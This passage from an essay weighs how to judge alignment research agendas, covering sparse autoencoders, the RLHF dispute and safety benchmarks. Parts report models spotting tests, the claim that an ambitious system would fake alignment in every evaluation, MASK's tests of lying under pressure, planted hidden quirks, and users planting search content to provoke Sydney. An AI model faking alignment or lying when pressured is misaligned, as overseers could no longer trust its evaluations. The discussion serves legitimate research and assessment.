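Others worry about what happens once researchers start optimising for a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly welcomes DeepMind's policy but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it stands for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile and argues that progress on a metric will crowd out progress in understanding because only the first is easy to score. Neither problem had time to arise in 2025, because DeepMind had trained the autoencoders used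 in the main tests before anyone proposed these tasks.

### The method in late 2026

Work on autoencoders continued. DeepMind itself released a second set, Gemma Scope 2, for its newer Gemma 3 models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies that applied autoencoders to language. Researchers have used them to detect unsupported answers, to study how models represent grammar in different languages, and to remove information about a text's language from a multilingual search system so that it matches texts by meaning.

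The 2025 result on steering now looks too harsh. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that Wu and colleagues had relied on bad labels, so they took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts, and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They then ran the same steering test on one of the same models, using the 50 best matches. For several of the websites' topics, features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in the original test.

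The comparison is not quite like for like, because Jørgensen and Hansen's method selects concepts that the autoencoder already represents well, while the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original list. Prompting also did better on the selected concepts, so they were probably easier, and it still beat the features. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that steering with features is a kind of "controlled damage" to the model, with little use in a product. They value it mainly as a way to check that a feature's label is right.

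Other recent results are less encouraging. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 test of methods for controlling the language of a model's answers. Steering with the model's ordinary activity scored 84.5 and steering with autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The Korean text and the HTTP request showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Some of the early evidence has also weakened, because autoencoders trained on networks with randomised weights can get average interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models.

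Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers to start with a well-tuned probe if they know what they want to detect, and with direct steering if they want to control a model's output. They find autoencoders more compelling when a reusable set of features helps people discover things or compare many questions. The 2025 conclusion about detecting known concepts has therefore largely held, and the dispute is now about how useful autoencoders are for discovery.

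Discovery is harder to test, but researchers can train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether a method finds it. In an exercise of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025, autoencoders looked useful until searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good alternative. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports experiments on models with planted quirks, including one about Italian food. It tested the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders on a small Gemma 3 model but left them out of its main results because background noise on ordinary prompts obscured most of the signal. It mainly found that the apparent success of interpretability methods depends strongly on how the researchers planted the quirk. A method that finds planted quirks might therefore still miss an aim that a model picked up in ordinary training.

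## Does a later verdict show who judged well at the time?

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in 2025, but this doesn't show that the researchers who took them up in 2023 had judged badly. Sensible bets often fail, and researchers sometimes succeed despite judging badly. It also isn't always clear what a later verdict applies to, because research agendas end for very different reasons, some unrelated to the quality of the idea.

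### How research agendas end

An agenda can end because somebody refutes the idea behind it, or because another method does the same job better. It can also disappear because so many people adopt the idea that nobody thinks of it as an agenda any more. Sometimes its supporters run out of time or money, and sometimes researchers lose interest although nobody has found a fault in the idea.

| Ending | A case from alignment | Does it count against the original idea? |
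|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Armstrong's proposal to compensate an AI system for being switched off | Yes, but not against corrigibility as a research problem |
| Outperformed | Sparse autoencoders as detectors of harmful requests | Yes for that use, much less for discovering unknown concepts |
| Absorbed into common practice | Training chatbots on human feedback | No, but wide use doesn't show that it solves the problem it was meant for |
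| Left for lack of time | MIRI's mathematical agenda | Very little, but it does count against the plan to have a theory ready in time |
| Unfashionable | Amplification with a person directing copies of a model | Not by itself |

When an idea is refuted or a better method outperforms it, that counts directly against the idea, but the idea is often narrower than people remember. Suppose someone backed debate in 2018. If they meant that two perfect debaters could lead a judge to the truth, they were backing a theorem that still stands. If they meant that the 2018 rules would work for debaters of limited ability, the discovery that a dishonest debater can hide an error in a long argument counts against them. If they only meant that some form of debate would eventually help people supervise AI, nobody knows yet whether they were right. Few backers wrote down which of these they meant, so it is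 hard to assess their judgement now.

Loss of interest is the hardest ending to interpret. Few people now work on amplification in its original form, probably in part because Ought's experiments with task-splitting were disappointing, so the loss of interest wasn't arbitrary. But neural networks were also out of fashion for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and the systems that alignment researchers now worry about descend from them. MIRI's secret engineering programme doesn't fit in the table, because outsiders can't tell which kind of ending it had.

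### What one failure says about a judge

Even when an agenda has clearly failed, the failure says little about the people who backed it if most serious attempts fail. Suppose good judges back an agenda that succeeds 10% of the time, and poor judges do so 2% of the time. A funder who is equally likely to be a good judge or a poor one backs an agenda, and it fails. This happens to good judges 90% of the time and to poor ones 98% of the time, so the probability that the funder is a good judge is now

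$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.48$$

The failure has barely moved it from 50%. Here is the same calculation for some other records.

| Record | Chance for a good judge | Chance for a poor judge | Probability that the judge is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.90 | 0.98 | 48% |
| Ten failures in a row | 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 | 30% |
| One success | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% |
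| One success in ten attempts | 0.387 | 0.167 | 70% |

It would take 35 failures in a row to bring the probability that someone is a good judge below 5%, and few people make that many large bets on research in a career. A success is much stronger evidence, because poor judges seldom have one. Failures would be stronger evidence in a field where most projects work. If good judges succeeded 90% of the time and poor ones 50%, a single failure would lower the probability to about 17%.

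The figures are only an illustration, but the pattern holds in any field where even good judges mostly fail.

Ten failures are much stronger evidence of poor judgment than one only if they are independent. If a funder backs ten agendas that all need another twenty years, and very capable AI arrives in ten years, the funder has made one mistake about timing. Likewise, someone who backed several deep learning projects in 2016 may have made one good guess about deep learning.

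How much a single success shows also depends on how common good judges are. If only one judge in twenty is good, a single success raises the probability that someone is a good judge from 5% to about 21%, so most people with one famous success would still be poor judges who got lucky.

### Knowing how it turned out

To use this calculation, an assessor has to know how likely success looked beforehand, and people are bad at working that out once they know the result. In "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, naming a different one to each group. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who had been told none. Being told an outcome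 also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. They later asked the same people to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

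A related mistake is to let the result affect one's opinion of a decision even when one knows the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to people and gave them the same information the doctor had. People rated the doctor's reasoning more highly when the patient did well, even though those whom Baron and Hershey asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't affect their rating.

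Readers of the 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers now know that deep learning went on to produce the leading systems, so the advisers who preferred it look wiser than they may have been. The written record helps correct for this hindsight, because it preserves the advisers' doubts and the forecasts Soares made before the reviews began.

### The dispute over RLHF

By ordinary standards, RLHF is the most successful product of alignment research, since companies use it to train most chatbots. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether developing it was wise.

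In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in that research. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong later. Because amplification and debate also depend on learning from expensive judgements, he wanted to get the simple version working first. He planned to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018, a timetable that turned out to be about 2.5 times too optimistic.

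Critics say that RLHF sped up the development of dangerous systems by making AI more useful and so more profitable. Christiano answered that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by "perhaps a few days".

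Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users and made it easy to try, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had already become.

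Part of the disagreement went away once the two compared assumptions. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

They disagreed much more about how much of this effect was due to RLHF. Habryka thought at least half of it was. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good conversations. He gave no figure, but if he put RLHF's share at a tenth, then using the middle of each man's range, RLHF would have brought powerful AI forward by 12 × 0.5 = 6 weeks on Habryka's view and 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 weeks, or less than two days, on Christiano's. Habryka's estimate would be 24 times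 Christiano's, although both men know when ChatGPT came out and what happened next.

Neither figure accounts for the chance that someone else would have developed RLHF at about the same time. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done so or found something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

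They also disagreed about what Christiano had said before ChatGPT. Habryka remembered him arguing that a lack of RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercial products, since otherwise more people who wanted to build products would have worked on it. Christiano said he had always expected somebody to develop it sooner or later. Habryka said he might be misremembering and suggested going back through their old comments. He was right to suggest this, because Fischhoff and Beyth's participants remembered their own predictions badly.

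### Looking for a world without RLHF

In early 2023 Microsoft seemed to have accidentally run the missing test of an alternative to RLHF when it released Sydney, a chatbot in its Bing search engine that was hostile to some users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the best alternative to RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product.

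Others pointed out that Sydney differed from ChatGPT in more than one way. It often repeated itself, which some earlier models trained without RLHF didn't do, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly. It could also search the web, and some users tried to plant material in its search results to provoke it.

It isn't even clear what "without RLHF" means. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 to imitate whichever of its own answers people had rated most highly. Some researchers call this supervised training, and others call it a kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If OpenAI had never developed RLHF in the narrow sense, it might have developed something nearly as good that differed mostly in name.

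Ngo sided with Habryka on this question in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the far larger GPT-3. He adds in brackets that OpenAI had trained the larger model by supervised fine-tuning, that is, on examples of good answers. That would be powerful evidence against Christiano, because it would mean that RLHF could make up for a model being more than a hundred times smaller than one trained by supervised fine-tuning.

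This misreads the chart he refers to. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared several kinds of model by measuring how often people preferred each one's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. People preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had no supervised fine-tuning, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the small model beat the large supervised one.

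Their results do support a weaker version of Ngo's point. The original GPT-3 did worst, a good prompt helped, supervised training helped more, and RLHF helped most. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised baseline's 73.4% of the time. This is a clear advantage, but we can't infer from a win rate whether ChatGPT would have attracted fewer users without RLHF.

Habryka had also argued that RLHF makes it easier to stop a model from saying controversial things. The evidence on this is mixed. When Ouyang and colleagues tested several models for offensive language, the supervised model was the least toxic, but people also liked its answers least, possibly because many were very short or made little sense.

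Ngo mentions an objection from Beth Barnes, who suspects that InstructGPT had become too closely adapted to the people judging it. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this by showing answers to people who had produced none of the training data. These people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original judges did.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

Correcting the chart weakens one of Ngo's arguments, but his main complaint doesn't depend on how many weeks RLHF saved. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, since he doesn't think he can reliably work out consequences on that scale. He objects to how people justified their work. They defended RLHF, larger language models and faster progress in general with claims about what others would have done otherwise. Nobody can check such claims, so it is easy to choose whichever one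 supports what you already wanted to do.

He wants other researchers to treat such arguments as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising their own employer in public. One critic replied that rationalisation is probably common, but that a rule this strict would also exclude many good plans.

Ngo is right to look at the reasoning, since a good decision can have a bad result, but it is hard to judge that reasoning without being influenced by the result. During the discussion, somebody pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of mainstream alignment research, had praised one of the early RLHF papers. Ngo wrote that this might move him a bit towards thinking that RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight". Another participant explained that Yudkowsky had mainly liked one experiment, in which OpenAI's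 researchers measured what happens when a model pursues the learned reward too hard. Even so, a critic's remark from the time was useful evidence of how the work had looked before anyone knew about ChatGPT.

Christiano's case also shows why it is risky to rate a person's judgement as a whole, since someone can be very good at predicting how AI will develop and much worse at deciding what to do about it. Ngo credits him with correctly arguing, against Yudkowsky, that AI would advance fairly gradually, and with seeing that researchers might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But Ngo thinks people then treated these correct predictions as evidence that OpenAI's strategy was sound.

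Good decisions can also leave no public record. Jan Kulveit recalled that in early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, but decided not to publish them and went on with theoretical work. The group got almost no credit for this, and until recently had trouble keeping staff and raising money. One reader suggested that people could publish a coded fingerprint of an idea and reveal the idea once others had found it. Another replied that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of work, and few people would do that for something they didn't mean to pursue.

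The same difficulty affects Ngo's more favourable opinion of MIRI, whose theoretical research he counts as real science. Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory influenced MIRI, objected that MIRI had itself planned for years to have a small team build a self-improving AI. He argued that a funder who gave MIRI more money in 2016 would have been paying for that plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He also argued that such a plan fails gracefully, because its first step was to understand how agents work, and MIRI would not have gone further without that understanding.

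This is an advantage of the plan, but MIRI never finished the first step, so nobody found out whether its staff would have been careful with the second. A later verdict that counts only harm will favour any group whose research didn't lead to a working system, whether the group was cautious or merely unsuccessful.

### Whose standards?

Sam Marks, who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, accepted part of Ngo's argument. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, so if those choices had made things worse, he ought to reconsider his own career. But he wasn't convinced they had. He thought Ngo had counted the ways alignment research sped up AI and had mostly assumed its benefits were close to zero.

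Marks and Ngo disagree more deeply about what good science looks like. Marks thinks researchers should study simple methods thoroughly before moving on to complicated ones. If debate seemed to work, he asks, how would anyone who had skipped RLHF know that the debate was responsible, and not just the human judgements used in training? Ngo thinks researchers learn very little by asking whether a method works. He would prefer them to investigate whatever is surprising, as Darwin did with birds and beetles. For example, he admires research on "grokking", where a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples.

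Ngo started with quite different research and came round to agent foundations slowly. He says he now understands why it can take decades for other scientists to recognise a breakthrough. Marks thinks it more likely that Ngo is overconfident in his ability to recognise progress and has fallen for an intellectual fad. Ngo's account fits both explanations, because he would feel that others were slow to catch on whether he had seen something important early or had talked himself into it.

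If most researchers come to share Marks's view, they will probably write histories of the field that describe RLHF as a sensible first step and agent foundations as a detour. If they come to share Ngo's view, they will write nearly the opposite. Either way, the verdict will rest on standards the losing side never accepted, so it can't show that the winners were right to choose those standards.

Part of the trouble is that people use "alignment" for different goals. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not with broader human values. Their method succeeded at that. Ngo wants a scientific understanding of intelligence that would help with systems far more capable than GPT-3, and InstructGPT did little to provide one. Someone could accept both claims. If there is no single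 goal called alignment, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues, a verdict that an agenda "worked" is incomplete unless it names the goal.

This also makes a success weaker evidence that a judge is good. Suppose a field wrongly counts 5% of failed agendas as successes, perhaps because they suit the school that won. A good judge will then appear to succeed 14.5% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), and a poor one 6.9% of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05). Starting from even odds, one apparent success raises the probability that the judge is good to 68%, rather than the 83% it would reach without these errors.

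Verdicts that disappoint the people giving them are less open to this problem. DeepMind's researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods and reported that they hadn't. Christiano, while defending RLHF, named what he considered the most compelling argument that his work had done little good. He had expected debate and task-splitting to start working in interesting ways on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had thought. On that argument, other researchers could have waited until somebody developed RLHF anyway, and spent the time on methods that work better with small models. Habryka and Ngo can accept that assessment without sharing Christiano's view of what alignment research is for.

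## What evidence of progress can contemporaries use?

Christiano could name the best argument against his own work because he had expected something specific that didn't happen. Anyone judging a research agenda while it is still running needs evidence like this, which could count against the agenda. Several signs provide some of this evidence, but they do so at different speeds and can mislead in different ways.

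### Results, attacks and predictions

The fastest sign of progress is a result that others can check. A reader can go through a proof or rerun published code within days, without sharing the researcher's view of AI. The academic who found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs in 2016 didn't need an opinion on whether the theorem would ever make an AI system safer. Because checking doesn't require such an opinion, it won't reveal whether a correct result is relevant to safety.

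Few alignment papers make their claims easy to check. Of the ten papers Navaie coded, only one met his standard for transparency and disclosure, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. A frank limitations section can make a paper seem trustworthy, but if nearly every paper has one, it does little to distinguish the good ones.

A claim also becomes more credible when people who would like to refute it try and fail. How much more depends on how different their attempts were. Suppose one agenda in five is sound, and a serious critic finds the flaw in an unsound one 40% of the time. If one critic tries and fails, the chance that the agenda is sound rises from 20% to 29%. If three critics work independently and all fail, it rises to 54%. If all three try the same line of attack and fail, it may be only 29%.

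Theorists can attack a proposal in an afternoon by imagining a case where it fails, but exposing the problem of hidden errors in debate took two and a half years and experiments with human debaters. An agenda can also go unrefuted because nobody has examined it. An outsider cannot distinguish this from an agenda that has survived criticism, so an assessor has to ask who attacked the idea and what they tried.

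Predictions take longer to provide evidence, but written ones are hard to reinterpret afterwards. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores. Someone who had thought the two men equally good forecasters should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, which offsets a little of the credit Ngo gives Christiano for predicting gradual progress.

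However, that forecast was about how fast AI would improve, and neither man's ideas for aligning AI depended much on the speed of improvement. Alignment agendas seldom imply a prediction that their rivals would dispute and a third party could score.

### Gains over a baseline

The comparison that lowered the standing of sparse autoencoders used a baseline that took very little work to build. For many safety methods, though, the relevant baseline is a more capable model with no extra safety work. If newer models do better on a safety test only because they are more capable overall, their scores are poor evidence of progress in safety research.

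In "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how often scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) track models' general capability. They combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, the weighted average that best separates the models. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

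The measure of agreement between capability and safety rankings runs from −1 when they are opposite to 1 when they are identical. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, it is 0.8. Agreement was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found that roughly half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models received worse safety scores.

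One approach credits safety research only with the part of a safety score that capability doesn't predict. Suppose existing models typically have a safety score of 20 plus 0.8 times their capability score. A company's new model scores 78 for safety, up from 60, and 70 for capability, up from 50. A model that capable would normally score 76 for safety, so only 2 of the 18 extra points need another explanation.

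A safety benchmark that correlates closely with general capabilities may still measure something important. A model that understands instructions better may do less harm, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The objection is that ordinary development would probably have delivered the same gain, so safety researchers shouldn't devote scarce effort to it or present it as evidence that safety is keeping up.

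Many tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are true, which mixes up lying with ignorance. In "The MASK Benchmark" (2025), Ren and other colleagues tried to build a better test. It first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by casting it as a company's press officer. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own stated belief. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, so the benchmark separated honesty from accuracy.

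Many benchmarks have more basic faults. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in "Measuring What Matters" and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Models have also become good at recognising tests. When Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human comparison group.

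Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) treats this awareness as a settled fact about current systems. It points out that a system with ambitious aims of its own, which wanted to be deployed as widely as possible, would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Such a system could beat every baseline on a safety benchmark and still be dangerous.

### What other researchers do with the work

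Other groups usually take a year or more to start using a method. Their use is good evidence that the method serves some purpose, though perhaps not safety. Companies adopted RLHF largely because people preferred the resulting chatbots. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language in well over a hundred studies, which shows that they found the tool convenient and interesting, but those studies don't change how it has performed against simple probes.

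Approval from a rival school is harder to win than approval from one's own. One researcher in the field, drawing on Kuhn, argues that people misunderstand what it means to work in a preparadigmatic field. In this view, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that everyone, including its rivals, already thinks are important. Researchers should therefore find out which problems other schools care about and use their own methods to solve one. The argument was a reply to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had advised people in such a field to spend a lot of effort explaining how they see the problem.

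Kuhn's account of Franklin supports the first piece of advice, since Franklin's theory won by explaining effects that the other schools had treated as basic. But a solution can only impress rivals who understand it, so some explaining is unavoidable. Their approval can also mean less than it seems to, because a rival may admire the skill in a piece of work and still think its question trivial. Funders who insisted on approval from every school would never support an idea that only one school could yet appreciate.

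Raymond Arnold's *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* (2024) proposes a different sign of progress, which is whether a paradigm leads to better ones. Arnold had asked Wentworth whether natural abstraction, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, was a good paradigm for alignment. Wentworth said no, but thought it was likely to lead to a better one. He guessed that the right paradigm was "maybe 3" paradigms away.

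Arnold later recalled Wentworth arguing with Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control. Control means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert the people using them. As Arnold remembered it, Greenblatt thought control already gave people a plan that would help, while Wentworth thought it would not lead to better paradigms. Arnold warned that he might have misremembered. Greenblatt couldn't recall the exchange but thought it plausible. He corrected Arnold's description of his aim, saying it was to get a huge amount of useful work out of AI systems.

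An assessor can ask Arnold's question about an agenda before anyone has adopted or attacked it. But the answer is a guess about research that hasn't been done yet, and Arnold doubted whether people could answer accurately. McMullin distinguishes the fertility a theory has shown from the fertility people hope for, and a new agenda has only the second. After a few years, an assessor can count the new problems the agenda has produced and check whether anyone outside the original group has worked on them.

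One reply suggested that researchers may find it easier to answer honestly whether the value of their work depends on its assumptions being right, or whether much of it comes from finding out where they are wrong. Another held that people agree much more easily that something works than on what it really is, so outsiders will always judge progress by solved problems, even if individual scientists should follow their own sense of whether they understand more than before.

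### The pull of easy problems

Nearly all of these signs favour work that quickly produces visible results. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) uses this point to criticise most of the field. It starts with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters, but Bob feels that he has and his funders can see his results, so he carries on.

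Researchers can become concentrated on easy problems without anyone using bad judgement. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year 80% of those on easy problems continue, but only 30% of those on hard problems do. After three years, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and one or two on hard ones. The easy problems would have about 95% of the researchers whether or not they were the right problems to work on.

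Wentworth adds two other causes. A company racing to build powerful AI will prefer the safety expert whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing. And newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem tend to flinch, turn to something easier and justify the switch. He blames this on recruitment from university clubs, whose members he thinks mostly lack the skill to make progress on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

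Two people reviewed Wentworth's post for LessWrong about a year later and scored it −4 and +4. The critic said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in a well-known training programme, and that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on. The critic also cited Leo Gao's reply that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. The favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

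An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had cited as a good example, also rejected his sweeping dismissal and defended research on sparse autoencoders and debate. The organiser shared some of Wentworth's concerns and had been flattered by the praise, so this disagreement was unexpected and should carry extra weight.

The flinching theory is also hard to test. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation, so researchers' rejection of his criticism can't count against the theory. One reader conceded that flinching might explain why people won't accept criticism of their own work, but wondered why Wentworth couldn't convince the reader's friends that agendas they merely liked were doomed.

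The selection argument is convincing even without the flinching theory. It implies that the number of people working on an agenda is weak evidence of its value, but not that popular work is worthless. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob assumes that Bob's work on debate has no bearing on the real problem, which is what Wentworth's critics dispute.

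A famous failure can also affect which approaches researchers pursue. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach like agent foundations was doomed. The history doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because MIRI had mostly run out of time.

### Records of judgement

LessWrong's annual review is one attempt to judge the whole field regularly and in writing. According to LessWrong, members spend two months nominating, reviewing and voting on posts that are one to two years old. The delay lets some of the initial excitement fade, but it is short compared with the seven years Cortes and Lawrence waited before looking at citations.

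LessWrong also publishes an earlier estimate of whether the review will select a post. When a post passes 100 karma, the site's score for readers' votes, a program opens a market on that question on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* (2025) explains why many of these prices mean little. Of 4,244 posts from 2024, 364 reached 100 karma, and the review picks about 50, so each market opens at 14% (50 ÷ 364). Nobody ever traded on some markets, so the price stayed at 14% for both an April Fools' joke and a serious research post.

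A trader can bet 86 units of play money against such a joke and receive 100 if the review leaves it out. When traders could still exchange the play money for dollars, the profit on one of these bets was only about ten cents, so few bothered. Even a price set by careful traders would only predict what LessWrong's voters will like.

The votes are also hard to interpret later. In the review of posts from 2020, members of the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers, put Ajeya Cotra's "Draft Report on AI Timelines" far ahead of everything else, while a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 did best in a weighted count of all voters. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, but in 2022, a few months after the vote, she moved it to about 2040. Voters may have been rewarding her method, which others went on using, but the scores don't show what they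 meant to endorse.

From 2016 to 2021 a writer known as Larks published an annual review of AI safety research for donors. He went through each organisation's papers and compared its output with its budget. In one of the early reviews, excerpted on the website Giving Compass, Larks admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed the organisations subjectively. In some years he wrote his donation decision in a simple cipher so that readers would reach a conclusion before seeing his. By 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation he reviewed.

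We can check a few of his judgements. He called MIRI's work a long-shot bet that its view of the strategic situation was correct, and said that on that view MIRI was basically irreplaceable. "Long shot" has held up, though it would also have fitted if MIRI had succeeded. In 2021 he reported that more advanced models did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more human misconceptions. That was true of the models of the time, but by 2024 Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better. He also said that research from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had impressed him in the past. The institute closed in 2024 after years of administrative trouble with the university, so this is not evidence of whether he was right.

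Readers admired the reviews, and *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* stressed that drawing conclusions from a year's research is much harder than summarising it. Larks later said that the reviews had come to take a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that he had never known how many people they helped. Readers gave them plenty of votes, but also gave plenty to posts that took much less effort, and he had little other feedback. This may partly explain why the field lost its most regular written assessments.

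The "shallow reviews" that followed mostly describe research rather than rate it. Unlike Larks's reviews, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) did not mainly aim to direct donations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links, gives critiques and rough staff numbers for many agendas, and records efforts that did not succeed. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. They admit to mostly capturing "legible work on legible problems", the bias Wentworth complains about. The reviews may be most useful to later assessors as a record of what people were working on, and which objections others had raised, before anyone knew the outcome.

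### Judging from outside

Many people who make decisions about AI research, including officials and donors, can't follow it closely enough to judge the signs of progress themselves. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. He suggested looking at how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications, any interests that might bias them, and their track records.

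In alignment, most of these indicators of expertise are weak. A novice can notice that one researcher in a dispute keeps ignoring the other's objections, but may only be picking out the better debater. Goldman pointed out that extra supporters add no evidence if they would agree with their leader whatever the leader said, and many alignment researchers learned the subject from the same few people. Most researchers' formal qualifications are in neighbouring subjects. Researchers on every side have possible sources of bias, since some own shares in AI companies and others depend on funders with strong views.

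Goldman considered track records the most promising evidence. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The mathematical olympiad gave outsiders a similar test of forecasts of AI progress. Nobody has an equivalent test for the claim that a training method will keep a far more capable system honest, at least until that system exists.

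C. Thi Nguyen's "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2020) describes cognitive islands, which are subjects where it takes expertise to recognise expertise. These subjects have no test that a novice can use and no link to another subject that has one. Car repair isn't an island, because an owner who knows nothing about engines can still tell whether the mechanic got the car to start. Nguyen doesn't think novices on an island are helpless, but he warns that someone with slightly mistaken ideas can pick experts who share them, learn from those experts, and become even worse at choosing the next ones.

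Experts from other fields can check some alignment work. A donor can ask a mathematician whether a proof is valid, or an engineer whether code runs. But a novice still can't judge whether the proof or the code matters for aligning very capable systems. Wentworth's plan runs into the trap Nguyen describes, because he would pick newcomers partly by whether they can see a way into the problems he considers central, and then keep them mostly apart from people who disagree. He could fairly answer that the existing field also chooses its members by its own standards.

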